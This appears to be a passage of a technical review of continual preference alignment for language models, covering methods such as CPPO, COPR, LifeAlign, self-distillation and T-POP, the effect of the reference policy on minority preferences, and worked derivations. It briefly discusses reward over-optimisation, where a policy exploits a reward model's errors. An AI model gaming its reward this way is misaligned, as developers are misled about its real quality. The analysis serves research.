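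$$\Omega_k=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left|\frac{\partial F(x_n;\theta)}{\partial\theta_k}\right|$$

This value replaces the Fisher information in EWC's penalty, so the penalty for moving a parameter with an importance of 2 is 20 times as large as for moving one with an importance of 0.1 by the same amount.

The importance formula doesn't use labels, so a developer could compute it on unlabelled conversations. Aljundi and colleagues saw this as a way to choose what a model remembers, since frequent inputs contribute more to the importance values. For a reward model, this would protect judgements about rare kinds of prompt less.

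For models with many outputs, Aljundi and colleagues recommend the gradient of the squared L2 norm of the output, which needs only one backward pass. This shortcut works poorly for a reward model because the gradient of *r*² is 2*r* times the gradient of *r*. An answer with a reward near zero would therefore contribute almost nothing, even though the zero point of a Bradley-Terry reward is arbitrary.

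Zhang and colleagues tested the reward model by how often it scored the human-preferred summary higher.

| Reward model | First domain | Second domain |
|---|---|---|
| After the first domain | 0.744 | – |
| After the second domain, with MAS | 0.720 | 0.748 |
| After the second domain, without MAS | 0.697 | 0.750 |

MAS halved the drop in accuracy on the first domain and barely reduced accuracy on the second. Compared with guessing, which would score 0.5, the reward model lost about a tenth of its advantage on the first domain with MAS and about a fifth without it. The first domain's test set holds 45,148 comparisons, so sampling error is too small to explain the gap, although a second training run might give a somewhat different gap.

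This is a fairly easy case because the second domain provided 40,291 new comparisons, whereas robotics researchers often have only hundreds or thousands. In *FLoRA* (2025), a simulated robot had to close a drawer. After fine-tuning on a small set of new preferences, the reward model gave high rewards only in a narrow region, and a policy trained on it learned to avoid the left side of the drawer. *φ-DPO* (2026), a method for models that handle images and text, replaces the reward model with a DPO-style loss on the grounds that updating one at every step is "not feasible". The Reddit results show that it is feasible, at least for two related domains and a small reward model.

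### Whether old scores stay the same

CPPO's ideal objective uses the new reward model to decide which old responses to preserve. Zhang and colleagues therefore assume that *r*ₜ and *r*ₜ₋₁ give about the same reward to answers on old prompts. The old model's accuracy of 0.744 and the new model's 0.720 don't establish this, because they don't show how often the two models disagree. If the new model misranked every pair that the old model misranked, they would disagree on only 2.4% of pairs. If they never made the same mistake, they would disagree on 53.6%. The true figure is probably much closer to 2.4%, because the new model started from the old one.

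Rewards can also change without affecting accuracy. Doubling every reward preserves the rankings but halves the relative strength of the KL penalty. It would not affect CPPO's sorting, because CPPO measures distances in standard deviations.

*HPSv3++* (2026) provides some evidence on the size of scores by updating an older image reward model on pictures from Qwen-Image, a newer generator. When the gradients from new and old data conflict, the method removes the conflicting part. The standard deviation of scores for pictures from the same prompt rose from 2.79 to 5.63 on Qwen-Image, but only from 3.53 to 3.65 on an older generator that the reward model already covered. An update can therefore leave the spread of old scores almost unchanged. This does not show that individual scores were preserved, because two pictures could swap scores without changing the spread. Unlike CPPO, the method also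 needs a batch of old data at every step.

A direct test for CPPO would be to score one set of old summaries with both reward models and compare the differences in score between summaries of the same post.

### The two-domain Reddit experiment

The main experiment is small by current standards. The policy is GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, and the reward model is a larger GPT-2 that Zhang and colleagues say has 1.3 billion. The policy first learns to summarise posts from Reddit's relationships forum, then posts from 28 other categories such as books, travel and cooking. A GPT-J model with 6.7 billion parameters, trained on the human comparisons from both domains, judges the summaries.

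The table gives the judge's score on all test posts after the second domain. The drop is how much the score on relationship posts fell during the second domain, so a negative number is an improvement. ROUGE measures overlap with the wording of a human-written summary.

| Method | Final score | Drop on relationship posts | ROUGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning in order | 1.498 ± 0.051 | – | 0.237 |
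| PPO, reward model without MAS | 2.502 ± 0.242 | 0.144 | 0.186 |
| PPO, reward model with MAS | 2.612 ± 0.191 | 0.080 | 0.188 |
| Iterated RLHF | 2.666 ± 0.124 | 0.061 | 0.200 |
| PPO with EWC on the policy | 2.801 ± 0.202 | 0.040 | 0.196 |
| PPO with a hypernetwork (a network that generates the policy's parameters) | 2.846 ± 0.177 | 0.028 | 0.201 |
| CPPO, heuristic weights | 3.099 ± 0.153 | −0.164 | 0.179 |
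| CPPO, learned weights | 3.207 ± 0.113 | −0.161 | 0.179 |

The two plain PPO rows differ only in how the reward model was updated. Protecting the reward model cut the policy's forgetting from 0.144 to 0.080, with spreads of about 0.02, so forgetting in the reward model seems to pass to the policy. The two rows' final scores differ by less than the spreads.

CPPO has the highest scores, but most of its lead over PPO has little to do with continual learning. After the first domain, when there was nothing to forget, CPPO with learned weights scored 3.180 and PPO 2.629, a gap of 0.55 that is nearly as large as the final gap of 0.60. CPPO also beats iterated RLHF, and Zhang and colleagues attribute this to PPO's instability. Their iterated RLHF used plain PPO, so the comparison mixes the effect of a better training algorithm with that of a different use of data. Retraining on all the data with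 CPPO's weights would separate the two effects.

Fixing some of the weights gives a surprising result.

| Weights | First domain | Second domain | Drop on first domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 1, β = 0 (plain PPO) | 2.629 | 2.687 | 0.080 |
| α varies, β = 0 | 2.012 | 2.436 | 0.142 |
| α varies, β = 1 | 2.476 | 2.520 | 0.051 |
| α = 1, β varies | 2.837 | 2.745 | −0.031 |
| Both vary | 3.180 | 3.085 | −0.161 |

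Varying the learning weight makes the policy worse than plain PPO unless the retention weight varies too. Selective retention helps by itself, even on the first domain, where it mainly stabilises training. Zhang and colleagues found that training became unstable without the retention penalty.

The judge's scores also call for caution, because they put CPPO's summaries above human-written ones, which average 2.903, and close to ChatGPT's, at 3.242. In a separate test on 100 posts with larger GPT-2 policies, human assessors rated the human-written summaries highest, with an average of 4.90, followed by ChatGPT's at 4.76, CPPO's at 4.73 and PPO's at 4.37. The assessors did prefer CPPO to PPO (*p* = 0.037), so the improvement is probably real, but the judge's scores overstate the summaries' quality. CPPO's low ROUGE is weaker evidence against it, because a good paraphrase also scores low, and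 ChatGPT's summaries reach only 0.193.

A published example helps show the scale of the scores. In the original post, a woman writes that her boyfriend prefers his friends' company to hers. After training on the second domain, CPPO produces an accurate summary, which scores 1.82. PPO with the unprotected reward model produces a summary that says the boyfriend has been with "his boyfriend" for three years, and it scores 1.44. If the judge's scores are ordinary Bradley-Terry rewards, this gap of 0.38 means that only 59% of people would prefer the accurate summary, which is surely too few.

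CPPO is also prone to over-optimisation. When Zhang and colleagues trained a policy for 100,000 steps, about four times as long as in the main experiment, the reward model's score rose well above the judge's. They suggest stopping early or checking the policy with another reward model. Updating the reward model repeatedly may also help. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, found that over-optimisation tends to fall over successive rounds as retrained reward models come closer to the true preferences. However, policies initialised in some of the ways they tested often failed to recover from early over-optimisation. CPPO starts each task from the previous policy, so it could carry over-optimisation into the next task even with a better reward model.

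## Newer ways to limit forgetting in preference updates

COPR and CPPO both penalise a policy for moving away from its past behaviour. Newer methods also edit the changes to a model's weights, train it on its own answers, or leave the weights alone. Chen and colleagues offer a general loss for continual alignment that helps in comparing them:

$$L_{\text{align}}=L_{\text{pref}}^{(t)}(\theta)+\lambda\,R(\pi_\theta,\pi_{<t})-\gamma\,M_{<t}$$

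The first term is the loss on the new preferences. The retention term *R* ties the policy to earlier policies or preferences. *M* is an optional step that consolidates or retrieves a memory of earlier preferences, and λ and γ are weights. The survey doesn't define *M* as a number, and a memory that didn't depend on θ would have no effect on training. The formula is therefore more useful for classifying methods than for training a model.

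| Method | Where it keeps the past | Place in the general loss |
|---|---|---|
| COPR | old answers with target probabilities | retention term |
| CPPO | the previous policy | retention term |
| LifeAlign | old examples and past weight changes | preference loss on old and new pairs, then a memory step |
| Training on the model's own answers | no separate store | changes the data behind the first term |
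| T-POP | a frozen model, with a small reward model for each user | none, because θ never changes |

### LifeAlign's preference loss

The survey lists LifeAlign among methods that use PPO, but its loss is a variant of DPO's. Let *r* be DPO's scaled gap between the preferred and the rejected answer. Li and Zhou multiply the DPO loss by a factor that shrinks as the gap grows:

$$L_{\text{FPO}}=-\big(1-\sigma(r)\big)^2\log\sigma(r)$$

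This method is called focalized preference optimization (FPO). The factor weakens the effect of replayed pairs that the model already orders correctly. The table below compares the sizes of the two gradients with respect to *r*.

| Scaled gap *r* | DPO | FPO | FPO relative to DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.881 | 1.077 | 122% |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.298 | 60% |
| 2 | 0.119 | 0.005 | 4% |
| 5 | 0.007 | below 0.00001 | 0.01% |

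Li and Zhou describe the two losses as nearly identical when the gap is zero or negative, but this overstates their similarity at zero. Unlike COPR's target, FPO sets no finite limit on the gap, but its gradient soon becomes too small for this to matter much.

The choice of reference policy matters more. If the developer replaced the reference before each task, every old pair would start with a gap of zero, and therefore the same factor, however well the model had learned it. Li and Zhou call their reference "unadapted", which suggests they keep an older one.

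After each task, LifeAlign adds a random 20% of the task's data to a replay memory of fixed size. When the memory is full, it discards the oldest samples first. A long enough sequence of tasks would therefore remove the earliest ones from the memory.

### Editing the weight changes

The second part of LifeAlign works on the weights. It uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a model's large weight matrices and trains two thin matrices for each. Their product is added to the frozen matrix. At the end of a task, Li and Zhou edit the changes to the thin matrices in four steps:

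1. Singular value decomposition splits each change into components of decreasing size. LifeAlign keeps the fewest components that account for 90% of the total squared size. With sizes of 3, 2, 1 and 0.5, the first two account for 91%, so it drops the others as noise.
2. It flattens the result into a vector and splits this into two parts. One part, *u*_∥, lies in the space spanned by the updates from earlier tasks, and the other, *u*_⊥, is at right angles to that space.
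3. It halves the overlapping part, so the refined update is *u*_⊥ + 0.5*u*_∥.
4. It adds the refined update to the model and stores a copy for comparison with later tasks.

Suppose the only earlier update is (1, 0). A new update of (0.6, 0.8) is refined to (0.3, 0.8), and one of (−0.6, 0.8), which partly reverses the earlier update, becomes (−0.3, 0.8). Li and Zhou regard the overlapping part as the conflict with past learning, but the rule halves it whether the new task opposes the old one or reinforces it.

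A second weakness is that LifeAlign edits the two thin matrices separately, while the model uses their product. So changes that are at right angles in the thin matrices can still interfere with each other in the model.

Chen and colleagues treat this procedure as an example of the memory term *M*, but it takes place after training, so it isn't part of any training loss.

### Results on six alignment tasks

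Li and Zhou argue that earlier tests of continual alignment used too few tasks. Their benchmark has six, in this order: following instructions, answering general questions, avoiding harm, being helpful, answering safely and answering truthfully. The main experiments use Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For each task, the model goes through supervised fine-tuning and then preference training. The language model DeepSeek-V3 compares the answers with reference answers and rates them from 1 to 10. The table gives these ratings as percentages.

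| Method | Final average | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|
| LifeAlign | 57.4 | +1.3 |
| Training on all tasks together | 57.0 | – |
| A separate model for each task | 54.8 | – |
| Plain replay | 49.1 | −6.7 |
| O-LoRA (a new LoRA module for each task, with a penalty on overlap) | 48.7 | −18.3 |
| EWC | 46.2 | −11.8 |
| CPPO | 46.1 | −10.2 |
| GEM (uses stored examples to restrict updates) | 45.1 | −10.5 |
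| Training on each task in turn | 44.5 | −9.2 |
| L2P (learned prompts, with the model frozen) | 34.0 | +3.3 |

For training on each task in turn, the paper prints a final average of 39.7, but the six task scores average 44.5.

LifeAlign matches training on all tasks together and scores 8.3 points higher than plain replay. Just after learning each of the first five tasks, LifeAlign averaged 52.9 and plain replay 52.6. Almost all of the later gap on those tasks therefore comes from better retention, as measured by backward transfer, whereas COPR's lead over DPO came mostly from better initial learning.

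LifeAlign's advantage over replay depends heavily on the model. Its lead is 3.5 points on Llama-3.1-8B but only 0.7 on Mistral-7B, where it also forgets slightly (−1.7). The results have no error ranges, so the Mistral lead may be due to chance. LifeAlign also did better than replay when the order of the six tasks was reversed on Qwen, with a backward transfer of +0.5 against −3.4.

Removing one component at a time shows that weight editing improves the final score more than the new loss does. Replay with ordinary DPO scores 49.1. The score rises to 51.8 with FPO alone, 55.6 with weight editing alone, and 57.4 with both.

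Li and Zhou discuss COPR but don't test it, so it is unclear which of the two methods is better. The results tables also lack a score for the original Qwen model, which had already had preference training. That score matters because O-LoRA averaged about 64.6 just after each of the first five tasks, far above the 51.9 for models trained on those tasks separately. Perhaps the judge preferred the original model's answers and O-LoRA at first changed them less. If so, some of the measured forgetting would be damage to abilities the model had before the first task.

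### Separate modules for separate tasks

O-LoRA's poor retention in this benchmark is surprising because it did well in an experiment by Chen and colleagues. They trained T5-Large, an older and smaller model, on text classification and on following varied instructions. O-LoRA lost 9.1 points on average from its best earlier scores, compared with 28.4 for EWC and 40.1 for a single LoRA module trained on each task in turn. The experiments differ in model, tasks and measure of forgetting, any of which could explain the reversal. Good retention on tasks with fixed answers is evidently weak evidence that a method will also retain preferences.

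A different approach keeps the modules separate. The survey describes two such methods, LEMoE and BaFT, which freeze earlier modules and choose or combine modules for each prompt. Freezing protects old behaviour only if the method selects the right modules. For example, a question about medication for a child may need the medical module, the safety module or both.

Chen and colleagues suggest storing safety rules in frozen layers and helpfulness preferences in small modules that the developer can update, but they know of no method that does this.

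In an earlier design, fast-slow online DPO (Qi and colleagues, 2024), two identical LoRA modules learn at different speeds, and an additional loss term guides their competition. To handle several domains, the method linearly combines the fast modules from each domain. This is simpler than choosing a module for each prompt, but a fixed combination applies some of every domain's preferences to all prompts.

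### Training on the model's own answers

Forgetting also depends on where the training answers come from. Supervised fine-tuning uses answers from people or other models, while in reinforcement learning the current policy generates its own answers, called on-policy data.

*RL's Razor* compares reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, using mathematics problems, chemistry questions and tool use, and on a model that controls a simulated robot. The reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty. At the same accuracy on the new task, supervised fine-tuning reduced performance on unrelated benchmarks much more than reinforcement learning did.

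The proposed reason is that many policies can solve a task, and reinforcement learning tends to find one close to the original policy. Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3 to two correct answers, A and B, and 0.2 to a wrong answer. If training removes the wrong answer and keeps the ratio of A to B, their probabilities rise to 0.625 and 0.375, and the KL divergence of the new policy from the original is 0.22. If the supervised examples contain only B, the target policy assigns B a probability of 1, and the divergence is 1.20. Both policies always answer correctly, but the second is much further from the original. For rewards of 0 or 1, and under some technical conditions, the paper proves that policy-gradient training converges to the correct policy closest to the original.

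The experiments also test how well this distance predicts forgetting. A curve based on the KL divergence on the new task explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-classification experiment and 71% in language models. In the image experiment, changes in the weights, scaled by the Fisher information that EWC uses, explained only 58%. This supports penalising changes in output rather than in parameters, as COPR does.

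The divergence seems to matter more than the training algorithm. In the image experiment, supervised training on labels chosen to minimise the divergence caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Similarly, a language model trained on answers from a model that had undergone reinforcement learning retained its abilities about as well as the model that produced the answers.

On the chemistry questions, SimPO, which learns from fixed pairs of answers much as DPO does, caused about as much forgetting as supervised fine-tuning. A simple on-policy method that learned only from correct answers did about as well as full reinforcement learning, so the protection came from on-policy data rather than from learning from bad answers. COPR and DPO also train on fixed answers, so they may lack this protection. But the SimPO pairs contrasted correct answers with incorrect ones, and pairs based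 on people's preferences might give a different result.

*Retaining by Doing* (2025) also attributes the low forgetting to on-policy data and tests how recent that data must be. Supervised training only on the initial model's answers led to severe forgetting, but generating new answers at the start of each pass through the data reduced it. This is a useful compromise because generating answers at every step takes a lot of compute.

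The severe forgetting in the first case is hard to explain by distance alone. If the training set kept only the initial model's correct answers, its distribution should have been close to the nearest correct policy. Perhaps repeated training on a limited sample makes the model memorise those answers and so moves it further away.

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains the difference through the two directions of the KL divergence. Supervised fine-tuning averages over the training answers, so it must raise the probability of answers the model would rarely have given, whereas reinforcement learning averages over the policy's own answers and mostly shifts probability among them.

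It is uncertain how far these results apply to human preferences. The tasks in *RL's Razor* have answers that a program can check, while a reward model gives graded scores and can be wrong. A policy that exploits the reward model's errors may move far from its starting point even though it trains on its own answers. In the CPPO experiments, the model trained with plain PPO, which is on-policy, still forgot some of the first domain.

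### A model that teaches itself

Reinforcement learning needs a reward, which a developer with only example answers doesn't have. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) use one model as both teacher and student. The teacher sees the prompt *x* and an expert's answer *c*, and the student sees only the prompt. The student writes an answer *y*, and training moves its probabilities for each next token towards the teacher's.

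Shenfeld and colleagues assume that the teacher approximates the optimal policy, which COPR also uses. Under that assumption, the reward formula behind DPO becomes, without β and the term in *Z*,

$$r(x,y,c)=\log\pi(y\mid x,c)-\log\pi_k(y\mid x)$$

where π_k is the current policy. An answer earns a higher reward the more the expert's example raises its probability.

They checked the assumption on tool use with a Qwen model of 7 billion parameters. The model chose the correct tool call 42% of the time by itself and 100% of the time when given an example for each prompt. The model with examples, which served as the teacher, had a KL divergence of 0.68 from the original model, compared with 1.26 for a model fine-tuned on the examples. The teacher was thus accurate and fairly close to the original.

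When one model learned chemistry, tool use and medical reasoning in turn, self-distillation largely preserved the earlier skills. Under supervised fine-tuning, each skill declined once training on the next began. The advantage depends on a model's ability to learn from an example in its prompt. With a 3-billion-parameter model, self-distillation did worse than supervised fine-tuning on chemistry questions, but it led by four points at 7 billion parameters and seven at 14 billion.

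Self-distillation takes about 2.5 times the computation of supervised fine-tuning and four times as long. It also has trouble changing how a model answers, for example making it write out its reasoning when it had not done so before. This could be a problem for preference updates that require a very different style. A later paper, *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026), is more cautious about the method. It describes near-seamless continual learning as a claim made by the method's proponents, and examines how related methods fail.

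These experiments used expert answers and factual questions, with no human comparisons. A developer could show the teacher the preferred answer from each pair, but the rejected answer would go unused. Shenfeld and colleagues leave learning from noisy examples and user conversations to future work.

### Adapting without changing the weights

Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *T-POP*, avoid forgetting in the main model by never updating it. They train a small reward model for each user and use it to steer the frozen language model as it writes. The score of a possible next token *v* after the text *y* is

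$$\text{score}(v)=\pi_{\text{base}}(v\mid y)+\omega\,r([y,v])$$

where ω sets the strength of the user's preferences. Suppose that one token has a probability of 0.6 and a reward of 0.1, and another has 0.3 and 0.5. The language model alone would favour the first. With ω = 1, the scores are 0.7 and 0.8, so T-POP picks the second.

For each request during the learning phase, T-POP generates two answers. The first follows the current reward model. The second also favours tokens about which the reward model is uncertain, so that the user's choice between them is more informative. T-POP then retrains the reward model on all of that user's choices. This is a small-scale version of retraining on everything, and it is practical because one user makes few choices.

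Qu and colleagues tested preferences for creative, verbose, concise and uplifting answers, with GPT-4o simulating the user. Most of the improvement came within 20 choices, and scores levelled off after 40 to 60. Averaged over three language models, T-POP scored 14.7% higher than Amulet, the strongest competing method, though on Llama-3.1-8B the two were almost equal (0.535 and 0.533).

A test with false feedback raises doubts about how much T-POP learns from users. It scored 0.656 with correct feedback and 0.451 with an untrained reward model. Reversing half of the choices at random leaves almost no information about what the user wants, yet T-POP still scored 0.610, keeping more than three quarters of its gain over the untrained model. Even with 90% of choices reversed, it scored 0.493. Qu and colleagues interpret the results for moderate noise as robustness, but much of the gain may come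 from the way T-POP generates text and have little to do with the user's preferences.

The main drawback of T-POP is that it answers more slowly. By default, it takes the 40 most probable next tokens for each of its two answers, giving up to 80 candidates. It scores every candidate for both answers, so a pair of 200-token answers can require 32,000 reward calculations. During the learning phase, the user also has to compare two answers each time. After that, T-POP writes only one answer, but it still has to run the reward model for every token.

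In return, one user's feedback does not affect anyone else's answers, and the provider can delete a user's preferences by deleting that user's reward model and stored choices. However, T-POP can choose only among tokens to which the frozen model already assigns high probability, so it cannot teach the model a new subject. It also does not yet handle long-term changes in a user's taste, which Qu and colleagues leave to future work.

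## How the initial policy shapes every later update

COPR, CPPO and LifeAlign all adjust an existing policy and limit how far training can move it. COPR's reference is the policy from the previous task, which itself started from the one before it. Tracing this chain back to the initial policy shows how much of that policy remains in every later target.

### Unrolling the chain of targets

The target for task *t* is π_{t−1} multiplied by exp(*r*ₜ/β) and rescaled. Suppose that training fits every target exactly and that nothing else constrains the policy, which rules out the replay constraints and the likelihood loss. Then π_{t−1} is itself π_{t−2} multiplied by exp(*r*_{t−1}/β). Repeating the substitution in the recursion of Zhang and colleagues gives

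$$\pi_T(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(x,y)\right)$$

For two answers A and B, this is easier to read in log-odds. Let ℓₜ be the logarithm of the odds on A after task *t*, and let *g*ₜ be A's reward minus B's on that task, divided by β. Then

$$\ell_T=\ell_0+g_1+g_2+\dots+g_T$$

Later rewards add to the starting log-odds ℓ₀ but never shrink it.

In the running example, the initial policy gives A a probability of 0.8, so the log-odds of A over B are ℓ₀ = log 4 ≈ 1.39. With β = 1 and scores of ±0.5, a group that prefers A adds 1 to the log-odds and raises A's probability to 0.916. A second group that prefers B just as strongly subtracts 1 and returns the probability to 0.80. The two groups' preferences cancel out, so the policy is still four times as likely to choose A as B. Under the 2025 scoring rule, the two random widths would rarely be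 equal, so A's probability would usually end somewhat above or below 0.80 on any given prompt.

The starting odds matter most when feedback is scarce or divided. If ten groups in a row preferred B, the log-odds would fall to about −8.6, and the initial preference for A would hardly matter.

Iterated RLHF also depends on the starting odds. A reward model trained on equal numbers of comparisons for and against A would score the two answers equally, and a policy retrained from π₀ would stay at 0.80. Both methods depend on the starting odds because they share the KL-penalised objective.

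### Two groups and the order in which they arrive

COPR does not fit each new target alone. Its ideal objective, which Zhang and colleagues approximate with a replay memory, is to minimise the summed divergence from all the optimal policies so far:

$$\min_{\pi}\;\sum_{i=1}^{t}\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_i}\big[D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_i^*)\big]$$

They do not solve it, so the solution below is not from their papers. It assumes that all tasks have the same prompts and equal weight, and that training reaches the exact minimum after every task.

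For one prompt, the sum equals *t* times the average under π of

$$\log\pi(y\mid x)-\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\log\pi_i^*(y\mid x)$$

By Gibbs' inequality, the minimum is the geometric mean of the targets, rescaled to sum to one. Its log-odds are the ordinary average of the targets' log-odds. Since target *i* has log-odds ℓ_{i−1} + *g*ᵢ,

$$t\,\ell_t=\sum_{i=1}^{t}(\ell_{i-1}+g_i)$$

Subtracting the same equation for *t* − 1 leaves *t*ℓₜ = *t*ℓ_{t−1} + *g*ₜ, and therefore

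$$\ell_T=\ell_0+g_1+\frac{g_2}{2}+\frac{g_3}{3}+\dots+\frac{g_T}{T}$$

The *i*-th reward has weight 1/*i*, while the starting log-odds keep their full weight. The second target starts from a policy that has already learned the first preference, so the first reward counts in both targets and the second in only one. The result therefore depends on who gave feedback first.

| Order of feedback | A after the first group | A after both, fitting only the newest target | A after both, ideal objective |
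|---|---|---|---|
| A's supporters, then B's | 0.916 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| B's supporters, then A's | 0.595 | 0.80 | 0.71 |

COPR's squared loss gives almost the same results as the KL divergence here. With a multiplier of 1 and no likelihood loss, its minimum again puts A at 0.87 in the first order and 0.71 in the second. A smaller β widens the difference between the two orders. At β = 0.5, A would end at 0.92 if its supporters came first and 0.60 if they came second.

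Because the weights fall with each new group, early preferences can take many later groups to reverse. If the first group prefers A, the next three must prefer B to outweigh it, because the weights of the second and third groups, 1/2 and 1/3, add up to less than the first group's weight of 1. If the first ten groups all prefer A, nearly 190 later groups must prefer B to cancel their effect. Iterated RLHF has no such order effect, since it pools the comparisons before training.

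In the real method, the multiplier changes these weights. With the KL divergence and one old task, the second reward's weight is 1/(1 + λ), where λ is the old task's multiplier. At λ = 3, A would end at 0.89 if its supporters came first. The multiplier also rises as the policy learns a contrary preference on remembered prompts, which further reduces the second reward's weight.

### When the prompts differ

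The 1/*i* rule may not hold if the tasks have different prompts. Each divergence then applies to a separate set of prompts, and a sufficiently flexible policy could match every target exactly. There would be no averaging, so each reward would keep its full weight on its own prompts. The initial policy would still contribute its starting odds, altered by any effect of earlier training on behaviour for those prompts.

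Most real cases probably lie between these extremes. Two groups may ask different health questions but disagree in the same way about how blunt the answers should be. Learning from one group's questions can then affect answers to the other's. The size of this effect depends on how the model generalises, which the formula does not describe.

The memory also covers only a sample of old prompts. If both groups ranked answers to the same 10,000 prompts, a 5% memory would hold the first group's targets for 500 of them. For the other 9,500, only the second group's targets would apply directly, so the result could be closer to 0.80 than to 0.87 or 0.71.

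Zhang and colleagues varied the task order, but their experiments can't settle the question because each task had its own prompts. A direct test would be to train one model on two opposing sets of rankings of the same answers, one set after the other, and then repeat the training in the reverse order.

### Answers with a low starting probability

An answer that the initial policy almost never gives starts with strongly negative log-odds against the alternatives, and each task can shift those log-odds only by a limited amount, which depends on β. Zhang and colleagues used β = 0.5 in the 2024 version. The 2025 paper does not report a value, so the table assumes 0.5 for both.

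| Scores for a pair, with β = 0.5 | Shift in log-odds | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 rule, fixed at ±0.5 | 2.0 | 7.4 |
| 2025 rule, average draw of 1/3 | 1.3 | 3.8 |
| 2025 rule, largest possible draw | 4.0 | 55 |

Suppose the policy gives the preferred answer 0.1% of the pair's total probability. The 2024 rule sets a target of 0.7%, and the largest draw under the 2025 rule sets a target of only 5%. If each new target adds 2 to the current policy's log-odds and COPR fits only the newest target, four groups in a row would have to prefer that answer for it to reach even odds. Under the 1/*i* weights, it would take 18 groups.

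Gaps of this size are common between whole answers because a response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports that Llama-2-7B had a perplexity of about 5 after standard RLHF, which corresponds to a typical token probability of about one fifth. At that rate, an answer three tokens longer than the alternative starts out 125 times less probable, more than twice the gap that the largest draw can offset. An answer ten tokens longer starts out nearly 10 million times less probable.

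COPR's code may average log-probabilities over tokens, which would make the gaps between answers much smaller. An answer with a typical token probability of 0.25 would lead one with 0.20 by only 0.22 in log-odds, so one ranking could easily reverse their order. But with averaging, the target would no longer be the optimal policy that the theory describes.

The likelihood loss works against the limit because it raises the best-ranked answer's probability without any reference term. The trained COPR model therefore depends less on its starting odds than the targets do. The size of this difference is unclear, since removing the loss barely changed average accuracy.

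PPO has a different difficulty with rare answers because it can reward only what the policy generates. An answer with a probability of one in a million has about a 10% chance of appearing at least once in 100,000 samples. COPR avoids this by using fixed candidates, so it can learn from an answer that its own policy would almost never generate. A smaller β would let it learn more from rankings that include such answers, but would also make the targets more extreme when the policy already matches the ranking.

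### How a reference policy can hide a minority view

Xiao and colleagues argue that the reference policy biases RLHF even if the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly. By their standard, if 60% of people prefer B to A, a well-aligned model should choose B 60% of the time. They call this preference matching. Under the Bradley-Terry model, it requires

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\frac{\exp\big(r(x,y)\big)}{\sum_{y'}\exp\big(r(x,y')\big)}$$

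The optimal policy for the usual objective has the extra factor π_ref. For a pair of answers at β = 1, let *p* be A's share of the pair's probability under the reference and *q* the share of people who prefer A. The trained policy then gives A a share of

$$\frac{pq}{pq+(1-p)(1-q)}$$

After the update, A's share of the pair's probability equals *q*, the proportion of people who prefer A, only if its initial share *p* is one half or the preference is unanimous. With *p* = 0.8 and *q* = 0.4, the updated share is 0.73, so the model favours A although most people prefer B. If *p* is 0.99, A keeps 92% of the pair's probability even when nine people in ten prefer B.

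As *p* approaches 0 or 1, so does the trained policy's share, whatever people prefer, unless they are unanimous. Xiao and colleagues call this preference collapse. Raheja and Pochhi use the same term for the limit in which β approaches zero, but in that case the policy responds too strongly to the reward, whereas here the reference policy outweighs the reward. Replacing the KL divergence with another *f*-divergence does not remove the bias.

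To see whether real models are this unbalanced, the team generated two random responses to each prompt with Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. The reference policy's share was usually close to 0 or 1, while the reward model's preferences were much more evenly spread. The team suspects that differences in length are partly responsible but has not established the cause.

These measurements probably overstate the effect on opinions. There are thousands of ways to recommend tea, and two of them may differ in probability by a factor of a billion while expressing the same view. The relevant comparison is between the total probability of all answers that recommend tea and the total for coffee. The argument still applies to these totals. If all answers expressing one view have the same reward, training multiplies their combined probability by the same factor as each answer's probability, so the view's initial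 share carries over just as a single answer's does.

Zhang and colleagues cite this work when they present bounded scores as protection against preference collapse. But the bound makes odds that were extreme from the start harder to correct, because it limits feedback for a rare answer as strictly as feedback for a common one.

### A penalty without the reference's odds

Xiao and colleagues looked for a penalty that would produce preference matching. Suppose there are *k* possible responses with probabilities πᵢ and rewards *r*ᵢ, and training maximises the average of *r*ᵢ + *R*(πᵢ) for some unknown function *R*. They find *R* as follows:

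1. Setting the derivative to zero, with the probabilities constrained to sum to one, gives *r*ᵢ + *R*(πᵢ) + πᵢ*R*′(πᵢ) = constant.
2. Preference matching requires πᵢ to be proportional to exp(*r*ᵢ), so *r*ᵢ = log πᵢ + constant.
3. Substituting this into the first equation gives *R*(π) + π*R*′(π) = −log π + constant.
4. The left-hand side is the derivative of π*R*(π), and integrating gives *R*(π) = −log π + *C*₁ + *C*₂/π.

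The terms with *C*₁ and *C*₂ add only constants to the average, so they don't affect the solution. That leaves

$$\max_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)-\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

The average of −log π is the policy's entropy, which is larger when the policy spreads its probability over more answers. Maximising expected reward plus this entropy is the usual objective with β = 1 and a uniform reference. With two possible answers, A and B, a reward for A that is 1 higher than B's would give A a probability of 0.73, whatever the policy's starting odds. If a developer added the rewards from two groups with equal and opposite preferences, the rewards would cancel and A's probability would be 0.50.

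However, a uniform distribution over all strings is a poor model of language. When the team trained OPT-1.3B with this objective, perplexity rose to 2,344, compared with about 7 for standard RLHF, and some of the output no longer read as natural text. Nearly all strings are meaningless, and the reward model has not learned to score them.

The team's solution is to drop the reference only for answers that it considers plausible:

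$$R=\begin{cases}-\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x) & \text{if } \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\ge\alpha\\[4pt]-\log\dfrac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here α is a threshold on the probability that the reference gives an answer. If the probability is above α, the answer counts as normal language and the exact value no longer matters. Otherwise the ordinary KL penalty applies, so this change gives little help to an answer that the initial policy almost never produces.

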